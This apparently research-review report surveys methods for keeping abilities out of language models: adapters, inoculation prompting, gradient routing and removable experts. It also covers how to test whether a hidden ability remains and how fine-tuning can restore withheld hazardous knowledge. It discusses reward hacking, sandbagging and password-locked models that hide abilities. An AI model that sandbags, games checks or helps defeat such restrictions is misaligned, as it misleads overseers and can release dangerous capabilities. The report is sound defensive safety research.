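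A frozen adapter may stop working as the weights around it change. To prepare for this, Zhou and colleagues trained the adapter alongside a model that was itself learning from harmful data, updating the adapter several times for each update to the model. But when they later fine-tuned at five times the learning rate used to make the adapter, the model learned some harmful behaviour. A new adapter made at the higher rate restored the protection.

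Training on the harmful examples also had effects that the harmfulness ratings did not measure. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 22.2 to 20.5 with the security vectors and to 19.6 without them. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model learned something unforeseen from the examples or trained for too long.

### Prompts and steering vectors

A sentence in the training prompt can replace the adapter if the model can already produce the behaviour. Two groups published this method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The resulting model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before each Spanish example. When tested without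 the instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on reward hacking, in which a model earns credit by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked. They trained a small model only on programs that passed a given test by cheating, and added a request to cheat to each training prompt. With two of the four requests they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training, presumably because it had still learned to follow instructions and write proper code.

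If the method works by making the behaviour unsurprising, prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern in four tests, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth test, on the small model just described, none of the prompts produced any cheating before training, yet some still protected against it. Making the behaviour unsurprising may therefore not be the whole explanation.

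*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced preventative steering, which works on the model's activations instead. It adds a fixed vector to them during fine-tuning to steer the model towards the unwanted trait, then removes the vector afterwards. Riché and colleagues tried it in three setups where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted behaviour, and it worked well in two.

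### Whether the trait is absent or only hidden

In a 2026 post, Riché and Warncke objected to the results of inoculation prompting. The extra instruction is always present during training but absent during the test, so the model could learn to show everything it was taught, good and bad, only when it sees that instruction. Some of the apparent protection would then come from the change of prompt.

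The evidence is mixed. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one telling the model not to write C#, protected far less than requests for the unwanted behaviour, so the content of the prompt matters a good deal. But when Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish, the instruction about Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals, as the objection predicts. The same may happen with adapters, since an adapter for an irrelevant trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait.

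The trait can also return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Tan and colleagues protected a model they had trained to write insecure code, but the system prompt "You write insecure code" still brought out misaligned answers on other subjects. Riché and colleagues tested prompts that should be harmless, including "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". These often revived the trait in models trained with inoculation prompts, but did not revive it in models trained with the basic adapter in any of three setups. A few prompts weakly triggered the trait in the gated version, and more prompts triggered it in a version that gates both adapters.

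Adapters probably do better because the model learns to associate the trait with extra weights, which a user cannot supply through a prompt. An automated auditor searched for triggers in 20 conversations per model and found none in the adapter-trained models that weren't also in the original model, though Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence. Directly asking for the trait still tends to work better on adapter-trained models than on models trained on clean data.

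Inoculation prompts are also sensitive to wording. In a test on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), Wichers and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to behave as though the user's solution was right. The prompt lost much of its effect when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond". Longer training weakened the protection in some of their other tests. Any remaining training pressure toward the unwanted behavior, however small, can add up over a long run.

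Riché and colleagues also cite a study of reward hacking in the training of production models. An inoculation prompt reduced the emergent misalignment that spread from hacking by 75 to 90%, but the model still learned to hack.

### Bias-only models

An earlier line of work on language understanding gives another reason to look beyond a model's answers. Researchers trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The datasets contained accidental clues. A second sentence with the word "not", for example, was more likely to contradict the first. To keep the main model from relying on such clues, they trained a weak "bias-only" model that could see little else, such as one that read only the second sentence. In a common version, the two models' probabilities are multiplied for each answer i and rescaled to add up to 1:

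p_i ∝ p_i(main) · p_i(bias)

The loss depends on this combined probability, so the push on the main model's score for the correct answer c is 1 − p_c. Suppose the main model is guessing among three possible answers. Trained alone, it would receive a push of 0.67. If the bias-only model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the push falls to 0.1. After training, the researchers discard the bias-only model.

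Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used probes to measure how easily they could extract the bias from the internal values of main models trained with methods of this kind. The harder the training pushed a model away from biased answers, the easier the bias was to extract.

A likely reason is that the clue sometimes misleads. When it does, the bias-only model is confidently wrong and the combined probability of the right answer is low, so training strongly pushes the main model to correct the error, which requires recognising the clue. A frozen adapter could have the same effect wherever it makes the model's predictions worse, so testing only the finished model's answers could miss what its weights have learned.

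### From tendencies to abilities

These studies mostly concern tendencies rather than abilities. GPT-4.1 can speak Spanish before and after inoculation, and will do so for anyone who asks. Llama 2 already contained much of the knowledge behind its harmful answers, and the security vectors kept training from making it give them. Preventing a tendency helps when a model would otherwise misbehave unprompted, but it does little to stop a user who asks for the behaviour.

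Riché and colleagues ran one experiment on a new ability. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 50,000 French answers written in a cipher. The cipher moves the first letter of each word 7 places along the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9, and so on up to 20, then starts again from 0. The French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning to write in the cipher, although it never saw a French word in plain text during this training.

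The adapter helped, but an instruction explaining the cipher did not, because the model could not follow it. Riché and colleagues first trained the adapter to encode text, using about 48,000 ciphered answers from another dataset. With the adapter attached, French was the main thing left for the model to learn from the task data. After they removed the adapter, the model answered in French and could not reliably use the cipher.

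The result suggests that the principle carries over to abilities, provided that the removable part really has the ability. The method requires a lot of extra training, since the developer must first teach the adapter the ability to be withheld from the model, and here that took almost as many examples as the task. The test was also easy, because the model trained without protection had barely begun to learn the cipher. Its decoded French scored only a little above 0.20 for quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A harder test would train the unprotected model until it had mastered the cipher, and then measure how quickly the protected one could learn it.

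### Directing what each text updates

Developers can avoid training a supplier in advance by letting a removable part of the model learn the ability during the main training run. Gradient routing does this by blocking some of the gradient so that chosen texts update only chosen weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced it in 2024. *Beyond Data Filtering* extended it to language-model pretraining in 2025 as selective gradient masking, which reserves a set of weights for texts labelled as dangerous.

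Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built on both methods to make one model that can serve users with different permissions. They call their method GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Each layer of a transformer has a block, the MLP, that processes each token's internal values separately. GRAM adds several smaller blocks beside it, one for each sensitive field. The layer's output is the sum of the active blocks' outputs:

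h_out = Σ_i m_i · E_i(h_in)

E_1 is the original block, which is always active, and the others are the modules. The switch m_i is 1 if block i is active and 0 otherwise. The core is E_1 and all the other weights the fields share, such as those that pass information between tokens.

The label on each batch of text determines which parts of the model help make the prediction (the forward pass) and which parts change in response to the error (the backward pass).

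| Text in the batch | Active in the forward pass | Updated in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with probability p_cr, one module chosen at random | Everything active |
| Sensitive field i | The core and module i | Module i always, the core with probability p_as |
| No label | The core and every module | Everything |

Developers can adjust three settings. Raising p_cr trains the core to work equally well with or without a module running, but too much random activation disturbs learning. Raising p_as lets the core learn more from sensitive texts, which improves the complete model's ability in the field but weakens the separation. p_af determines how often the program draws from each sensitive field. After training, the developer switches on the modules that a user is allowed to have and removes the rest.

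In the main experiments, p_as was 0.3 or 0.5, so the core updated on 30 to 50% of the batches of sensitive texts. In the chess experiments described earlier, leaving in just 3% of the examples made a missing skill much easier to learn later. But the chess models trained on those examples without help, whereas in GRAM, module i is active whenever the core processes a text from field i.

In the earlier example of a question with ten possible answers, a p_as of 0.5 gives the core an average push of 0.45 before the module has learned the field. Once the module has raised the right answer's probability to 0.99, the average push is only 0.005. The core is therefore most exposed at the beginning.

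### Measuring the separation

Roland and colleagues compare models by a compute ratio. For each kind of text, they fit a curve L(s) to the loss of an ordinary model, trained on everything, after s steps of training. They then read the curve backwards to find how many steps the ordinary model needed to reach a given loss. If a model M has loss ℓ(M) and the fully trained ordinary model has loss ℓ(ordinary), then

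compute ratio = L⁻¹(ℓ(M)) / L⁻¹(ℓ(ordinary))

A model that predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training has a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology. The ideal ratio is at least 1 for permitted fields and 0 for withheld ones. No competent model gets near 0, because general knowledge of English helps it predict any text. The realistic minimum for a withheld field is the ratio of a model that never trained on that field, so that is the useful comparison.

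The simplest test of GRAM used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had modules, and the other 44 made up the general text. With the module for stories about a deadline removed, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.61 on those stories, slightly below the 0.65 of a model that had never trained on them. This may be because GRAM's core was a little weaker overall, at 0.94 on the general stories against 0.96. On topics whose modules stayed on, GRAM averaged 0.95, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data.

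The method also worked with more sensitive topics, using up to 20 modules and the same total amount of sensitive text. Performance on permitted topics stayed close to the ordinary model's, but performance on withheld topics rose modestly, so the separation became somewhat less complete.

### Four specialist fields

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and computer code. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million weights. The general text contained scientific papers in the same format, so the modules could gain little by learning that format.

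GRAM's results were close to those of data filtering on general text, permitted fields and withheld fields. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions the researchers wanted, one with no sensitive field and one for each of the four sensitive fields. GRAM needed a single run, which took no more computation than training the ordinary model.

Roland and colleagues also tested how easily fine-tuning could restore ability in the withheld fields. They trained each model on about half a million tokens from each missing field and kept the version with the lowest loss. GRAM resisted about as well as the filtered models. An unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about a subject, had looked successful before this fine-tuning but lost most of its effect. Half a million tokens is a little over 1% of what the ordinary model saw of each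 field, so the test represents an attacker with modest resources. They expect more data would restore some of the ability even in filtered models.

A simpler approach did equally well in these tests. The researchers trained a core on general text only, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each field. The core never sees sensitive text, so there is no need to reduce the training pressure to learn from it. If every text is labeled correctly, this approach is a good option, and GRAM's extra complexity needs another justification.

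One advantage of GRAM is that its modules work together. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and a verified researcher might need both virology and cybersecurity. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on in this experiment. The adapters did worse in every field when all four were on.

### When half the labels are missing

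GRAM had its clearest advantage when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as general, so their cores learned from the sensitive texts in it. Their compute ratio on withheld fields was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM (lower means better removal).

On unlabelled text, GRAM runs every module and updates the whole model. Roland and colleagues think the labelled examples have by then made each module specialise. When the model trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the virology module does most of the predicting and most of the learning, which they call absorption. In this report's terms, the module acts as the resource and leaves the core less to learn. They have not yet tested this explanation directly.

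Supplying an ability during training therefore seems most valuable where filtering is weakest. But real labelling errors may be harder to absorb, because a classifier is most likely to miss unusual texts, such as a forum post that explains a laboratory technique in everyday language, and a module trained on journal papers may not respond to those. A developer could test this by leaving out the labels that a real classifier gets wrong, instead of leaving out half of all labels.

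### Larger models

The researchers also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data with model size to make the best use of compute. They permitted virology and withheld the other three fields. As the models grew, the compute ratio on withheld fields fell for both GRAM and filtering, while performance on general text and virology did not deteriorate.

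Roland and colleagues suggest that small models spend most of their training learning general language, which a model can pick up from any text. Larger models go on to learn details of each field that general text doesn't teach, so withholding a field would leave a bigger gap in them. The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because the half a million tokens used for fine-tuning were a smaller share of what they had trained on.

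These trends are encouraging, but the evidence is weaker for the largest models tested. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and the 5-billion-weight GRAM model did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to poorly matched settings. Leading models are far larger than any of these. All the scores also measure how well a model predicts text, which only indirectly indicates whether it can carry out a dangerous task.

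### Removable experts in a finished model

GRAM has to be in place from the start of pretraining, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether later instruction tuning would preserve the separation. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, started with pretrained models and tested them after ordinary post-training. Their method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many sub-networks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

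They first identified the experts that the model uses much more on hazardous text than on general text. In each layer, they copied eight of these into new experts and weakened the originals. They then trained the model on both kinds of text. On hazardous text, they updated only the new experts. On general text, they ran the model without the new experts and updated only the old ones. Extra loss terms trained the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. Finally, they removed the new experts and applied a light round of unlearning to the remaining model.

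The main measure is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The original Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on its biology questions. Removing the new experts lowered the score only to 62.9%, so the old weights still accounted for most of the score above guessing. The round of unlearning then lowered it to 32.4%. Putting the experts back raised it to 80.8%, so they held enough to restore almost all of the ability.

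The complete procedure also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Most of that loss was in biology and health subjects related to the withheld subject.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material left out. They tried removing the experts before fine-tuning, and also putting them back for the fine-tuning and removing them at the end.

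| Model and WMDP subject | Original, fine-tuned | Experts removed, before fine-tuning | Experts removed, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with experts, then removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 84.0 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 84.5 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.8 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 55.3 | 28.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 59.1 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
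| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 51.1 | 29.4 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

Keeping the experts attached during fine-tuning gave a lower score in all six cases. Jin and colleagues' explanation is that the router sends tokens related to the hazardous subject to the new experts, so removing those experts also removes most of the resulting updates. Roland and colleagues explain absorption in a similar way. These results are good evidence that supplying an ability from a removable part can protect the remaining weights in models of practical size. The best unlearning method that Jin and colleagues compared with REX did worse. On Qwen3.5, its biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3% after the same fine-tuning.

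The lower scores in the last column depend on the developer doing the fine-tuning before release. Someone who downloads the stripped model and trains it further doesn't have the experts to attach, so their case matches the second-to-last column. There, Qwen3.5's biology score rose by more than 30 points after training on text that was not about biology. It returned almost exactly to its level after the experts were removed and before the unlearning, and the same happened with Intern-S2. In those two models, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the unlearning but not the effect of removing the experts. Gemma 4 also kept some of the benefit of the unlearning, ending at 55.7%, compared with 70.2% after removal alone.

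## Testing whether the model learned the ability anyway

A low score with the resource disconnected may mean that the weights lack the ability, or only that the model isn't showing it. Removing the experts from Qwen3.5 and then unlearning brought its score on hazardous biology close to chance, but fine-tuning on ordinary instructions nearly doubled that score. To tell which explanation is right, a developer needs to compare the model with others and try several ways of eliciting the ability.

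### The procedure

1. Choose two tests before training. One should measure the withheld ability and nothing else, and an ordinary model should do well on it. The other should measure general ability.
2. Obtain three models of the same design: the restricted model, which trained with the resource; an ordinary model, which trained on the same data without it; and a never-exposed model, which trained without the data that teach the ability. The never-exposed model's score is the floor.
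3. Disconnect the resource and run both tests on all three models.
4. Try harder to draw the ability out with prompts, probes and brief fine-tuning, making the same effort with each model.
5. Train all three models on the withheld ability and record how quickly each one learns it.

The ordinary model has to do well on the first test because otherwise there is nothing to withhold. Feldman and colleagues report that their largest model scored 21.7 with its database and 0.5 without it on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions. But the ordinary model scored only 1.3, so training with the database can't have kept much out.

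The general test keeps researchers from mistaking a broken model for a restricted one. In experiments on children's stories, Roland and colleagues included DEMix, an older method that gives each topic its own block and has no shared core block. Its compute ratio on withheld topics was 0.26, far below the 0.78 of models trained on filtered data. But its ratio on general stories was only 0.25, so DEMix had hardly learned to predict stories.

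The never-exposed model is the hardest to obtain because it takes another full training run and the developer has to find every text that teaches the ability. The difficulty of finding those texts may be why they used a resource in the first place. For facts, an easier method is to invent two groups of people with the same kinds of names and biographies, put one group into the training text with lookups, and keep the other out. The restricted model's score on the second group then estimates the floor, so the developer doesn't need a third model. The first group should appear about as often as the real people whose details the developer wants to withhold, since models memorize repeated facts better.

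### Calculating the retained share

The retained share compares the three scores:

retained share = (s_off − s_floor) / (s_ordinary − s_floor)

Here s_off is the restricted model's score with the resource disconnected, s_ordinary is the ordinary model's score, and s_floor is the score of a model never trained on the data. A share of 0 means the restricted model does no better than the never-trained one, and a share of 1 means the resource kept none of the ability out.

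On T-REx, the largest model that Zhao and colleagues trained with a database scored 38.5 with the database off, and the ordinary model scored 52.0. They had no never-exposed model to compare on this test, so the floor is unknown. The retained share would be 38.5/52.0, or 74%, if the floor were 0, and (38.5 − 20)/(52.0 − 20), or 58%, if it were 20.

| Assumed floor on T-REx | Retained share |
|---|---|
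| 0 | 74% |
| 10 | 68% |
| 20 | 58% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 38.5 | 0% |

The published scores therefore don't settle how much the model trained with the database memorized. It may have memorized three quarters as much as the ordinary model, or nothing at all and guessed well. The scores do show that the database kept something out, because the 13.5-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on what a model could score by guessing alone.

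Zhao and colleagues did have a never-exposed model for their deletion test on invented authors, but that test covers only facts added in fine-tuning.

The share is unreliable when the ordinary model scores only slightly above the floor, because a small error in any score then changes the share a lot. A share far below 0 suggests damage, as with DEMix. A share well above 1 suggests that the test rewards something other than the ability, such as the vague but accurate biographies that may have raised Co-LMLM's FactScore.

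### What disconnecting the resource can hide

A network that has always received input from an outside resource may fail without it simply because the input is missing. Samuel and colleagues trained models with paraphrases, and every layer received values computed from the paraphrase. When they removed this input without replacing it, the smallest model scored 0 on T-REx, as if it had learned no facts. They then replaced the missing input with a linear layer, which they call a patch, and trained only the patch on more pretraining text.

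| Weights in the model | Ordinary model | Trained with paraphrases, no patch | Trained with paraphrases, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 39.2 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| 28 million | 47.4 | 8.9 | 36.3 |
| 98 million | 53.6 | 31.4 | 41.5 |

Without the patch, the scores would have greatly exaggerated how well the paraphrases kept facts out, especially in the smaller models.

A patch could also fail in the opposite way, by learning facts itself. To check, Samuel and colleagues added patches to the ordinary models, which had never received paraphrases and didn't need patches. The T-REx scores changed by less than one point. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the ordinary models already knew many of the facts, so training put little pressure on the patch to learn them. The pressure is greater in a model that lacks the facts. If each patch is a full matrix, the patches added about 7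 million weights to the largest model, enough to store many facts. Training the patch on text that leaves out the tested facts would settle the question.

Co-LMLM's database returns ordinary text, so Feldman and colleagues had no missing input to replace. They subtracted 100 from the model's score for each lookup marker before the softmax. This makes the markers' probabilities practically zero, so the model has to continue in plain words.

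Suppressing the markers can't add knowledge to the model, but it can hide knowledge the model has. Suppose the model gives the opening marker a probability of 0.95 at the point where a date belongs. Blocking the marker makes every other token twenty times as likely, and the model has had little practice choosing among them. It may write "in the eighteenth century" even though its weights hold the exact date. Questions that require a specific answer reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

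The safest approach is to disconnect the resource in several ways and take the highest score. The developer could suppress the markers in one run and have the database return an empty reply in another. The prompt shouldn't mention the missing resource, because the crop-and-zoom models did worse when their prompt described a tool they couldn't use.

### Trying harder to draw the ability out

Of the stronger tests, few-shot prompting takes the least effort. It puts several worked examples in the prompt, which show a model that normally looks up answers to give them directly. This can expose an ability that the model has but doesn't use in the test's format. Anyone who can write a prompt can do the same, so ordinary users can get around a restriction that fails this test. The never-exposed model should get the same examples, because a model can sometimes work out a simple rule from them.

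Probes can find an ability that never reaches the output, as in the chess network that computed the right move and then played another. The probe must be too simple to learn the task itself. Samuel and colleagues used probes to test grammar, and kept them linear to measure what the model had already learned. To test for facts about people, the developer should train the probe on some people and test it on others, then also run it on the never-exposed model. If it does equally well there, it is picking up clues such as the nationality a surname suggests. A probe can't show that the model can use what the probe finds.

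Fine-tuning on a small sample is a stronger test because it changes the weights. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way to recover abilities from models that sandbag, or deliberately underperform. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

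For facts, it is easy to tell whether fine-tuning recovered an ability or taught it. Learning one stranger's date of birth doesn't help a model state another's, so the developer can fine-tune on some people and test on the rest. If the model then scores well above the never-exposed model given the same training, the facts were already in its weights. Skills are harder to judge because practice on some sums does teach a model to do others, and the developer can measure how much only by giving the never-exposed model the same practice.

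In their story experiments, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short extracts from each withheld topic. The table gives average compute ratios on the withheld topics, and the ordinary model's ratio is 1 by definition.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (never exposed) | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM, modules removed | 0.766 | 0.855 |
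| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.840 | 0.983 |

The floor also rises, from 0.780 to 0.870, because a never-exposed model learns from the extracts too. Using the floor from each column, MaxEnt's retained share rises from 27% to 87%, while GRAM's stays slightly below 0. These figures are rough because MaxEnt's ratios have margins of error of 0.05 to 0.06 and the paper gives no ratio for the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. If that ratio were above 1, MaxEnt's retained share would be lower than 87%. The figures still agree with the later test on specialist fields, where MaxEnt also lost most of its effect.

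In that later test, Roland and colleagues went through the sample up to 200 times, giving the attacker a fair chance to use it fully. But testing with a fixed sample measures recovery at only one amount of data.

### Reading a relearning curve

A full relearning curve tracks the restricted model's score or loss during further training until it matches the ordinary model. The developer can divide the number of examples the restricted model needs to reach a given score by the number the never-exposed model needs. A ratio near 1 means that training with the resource left nothing in the model that saves an attacker work, which is close to Google DeepMind's standard for removal. In the chess experiments, models that had unlearned a skill needed only one twentieth to one fifth as many examples as never-exposed models.

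Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure the whole curve. They point out that a hidden ability and an absent one can give the same score before any training, and differ only in how much information the model has to take in from the examples. They measure this as

EDL = Σ_i (ℓ_i − L_final)

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on new examples. EDL is therefore the area between the learning curve and the level at which it ends.

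Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2.3 per answer and end at 0.1. One improves suddenly after 5 examples, because training only had to select one of its existing abilities, and the other improves after 500. The areas between their loss curves and the final loss are 5 × 2.2 = 11 and 500 × 2.2 = 1,100. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts these to about 16 and 1,600 bits. A test before training would find no difference between the two models, because they start at the same loss.

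Donoway and colleagues present their examples as simplified illustrations of how learning might go. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast in actual language models. When a model already had the ability, a few bits of information in a single example could often unlock a large part of its best performance.

Part of an early rise may come from the model learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend computing the loss only on the answer tokens. A developer could also first train all three models on the answer format with unrelated questions, so that the restricted model doesn't use its first examples to learn to answer without lookup markers.

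A flat beginning can mislead as well. Donoway and colleagues describe an ability made up of n separate pieces, where the model needs all of them and each example teaches one at random. On average, it takes

n · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

examples to meet every piece. With 100 pieces that is about 520 examples, and a developer who stopped at 200 might wrongly conclude that the ability was very hard to learn. The same arithmetic shows why the finishing point alone is a poor measure of what a model retained. A model that already has 90 of the 100 pieces still needs about 290 examples to meet the last ten. It has kept nine tenths of the ability and yet takes more than half as long as a model that starts with none. Testing the pieces separately would reveal this.

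The choice of text for measuring the loss matters too. If learning a rule saves one bit on each input where it applies, and it applies to 1% of inputs, the average loss falls by only 0.01 bits. A developer who measures the average loss over thousands of virology papers could miss the return of one dangerous procedure.

All these measurements depend on the training method, because a higher learning rate can speed up learning in one model and disrupt it in another. The developer should try several settings on each model and compare the models' fastest learning curves, since an attacker would also look for the fastest setting.

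### How far to trust a negative result

Researchers check their methods for finding hidden abilities on models in which they have deliberately hidden one. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the ability completely without the password. Training on one hidden ability could also bring back others, even some locked with different passwords.

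They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, such as when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of any person. This should be less of a problem for an ability that a resource supplied, because the resource can provide the demonstrations. A database contains the right answers, and a chess engine can produce as many strong moves as the test needs. However, training on these demonstrations is distillation and will also teach the ability to a model that never had it, so the test still needs the never-exposed model for comparison.

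Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared several methods for eliciting hidden abilities from password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. They report that fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting and prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer, worked fairly well. Steering the model's internal activations was ineffective.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) later disputed the last finding for multiple-choice questions. Interventions on internal values matched fine-tuning across eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, these interventions recovered 94 to 99% of the hidden performance in two versions of Mistral-7B but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. A negative result from one method can therefore be due to the method itself or to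 how well it suits the model.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, caution that success with models that reveal hidden knowledge easily is weak evidence of success in harder cases. They add that some models continue to withhold knowledge under prompting and unrelated fine-tuning.

Training with a resource doesn't normally reward a model for hiding what it knows, so a restricted model should be easier to test than one trained to deceive its testers. The developer can check the tests by running them on a copy of the ordinary model with the same ability password-locked. If the tests detect the ability in that copy but not in the restricted model, that is reasonable evidence that attackers with similar methods, and no more data or computation than the developer used, couldn't get it out of the restricted model either. A negative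 result means very little if the tests also miss the ability in the password-locked copy.

The table assumes that the restricted model did normally on the general test.

| Result for the restricted model | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Low score, and relearning about as slow as the never-exposed model's | The tests found no sign of the ability in the weights. How long this delays an attacker depends on how hard the ability is to learn from nothing. |
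| Low score, but fast relearning | If the never-exposed model is much slower, the weights kept the ability or much of what it consists of. If it is just as fast, the ability is easy to learn. In both cases the restriction may stop people who can only write prompts, but gives little protection against anyone who can fine-tune. |
| Failure only in the format used in training | The model has the ability and has learned not to use it in that setting. An ordinary user may be able to bring it out with a different prompt. |
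| High score | If the floor is much lower, the resource did not keep the ability out. If the floor is about as high, the model can guess or infer the answers, and the test can't show whether it learned them. |

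## How a withheld ability can return after training

A model that passes these tests can still gain the ability later. Someone may train it further, put the missing material in its prompt, or let it write a program that does the same work. A model may also use the material left in its training data to infer what its developer withheld.

### Further training

The most demanding tests of relearning have used filtered models, which are trained on data without the relevant texts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed documents about areas of biology that people could misuse, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase, and the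 models showed no apparent loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the withheld knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test used for REX. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, without comparing them, and did no better than chance. Some of the score that remained after REX removed its experts may likewise have come from clues in the answers.

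The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the collection of about 24,000 documents that the test's questions came from. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier methods of protecting a finished model fail within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal values when the withheld subject comes up.

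The attack was small, using about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computation, since WMDP and its documents cost over $200,000 to produce. The difficulty of getting data offers less protection for a model trained with a resource, because an attacker who can access the resource can use it to produce the data.

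Unlearned models are much easier to restore. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. If Y is the answer to a question and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, they require

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The weights must give no clue to the answer. They should look the same whether the World Health Organization began in 1948, as it did, or in 1949.

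"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" describes an experiment in which Llama 3 8B was made to unlearn a set of facts, retrained on four fifths of them and tested on the rest. The facts were chosen to reveal little about each other, so most of the answers that came back must have been in the weights already. For facts learned in pretraining, the model's accuracy on the test was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods when they did little damage to other knowledge.

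This ratio does not correct for guessing. For example, if the original model scored 70% on a four-choice test, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored about 62%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would lower the ratio to 81%, so the unlearned model would still retain most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger got a different result for facts learned in fine-tuning. They taught the model the birth years of invented people, then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the ratio stayed below 35%, so accuracy after retraining was also below 35%. A model that had never learned these birth years reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so the two methods had left little to recover. The deletion tests on LMLM and Co-LMLM also added their facts in fine-tuning, and may therefore make deletion look easier than it would be for facts learned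 in pretraining.

Filtering can also target individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withheld medical knowledge from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights while trying to preserve knowledge of the rest of biology. In one version, they replaced medical tokens with a placeholder. In another, they used loss masking, so the tokens stayed in the model's input but the model was not trained to predict them. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table compares how many fine-tuning tokens this took for the largest filtered models with how many it took after RMU, a leading unlearning method.

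| How the developer withheld medicine | Tokens needed to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing documents | 1.5 times as many |
| Masking the loss on medical tokens | 3 times as many |
| Replacing medical tokens | 13 times as many |

As models grew, an attacker could restore the ability with a smaller fraction of the developer's pretraining compute, whichever method had been used to withhold it. That fraction fell fastest for RMU, an unlearning method, so the advantage of filtering over unlearning grows with scale.

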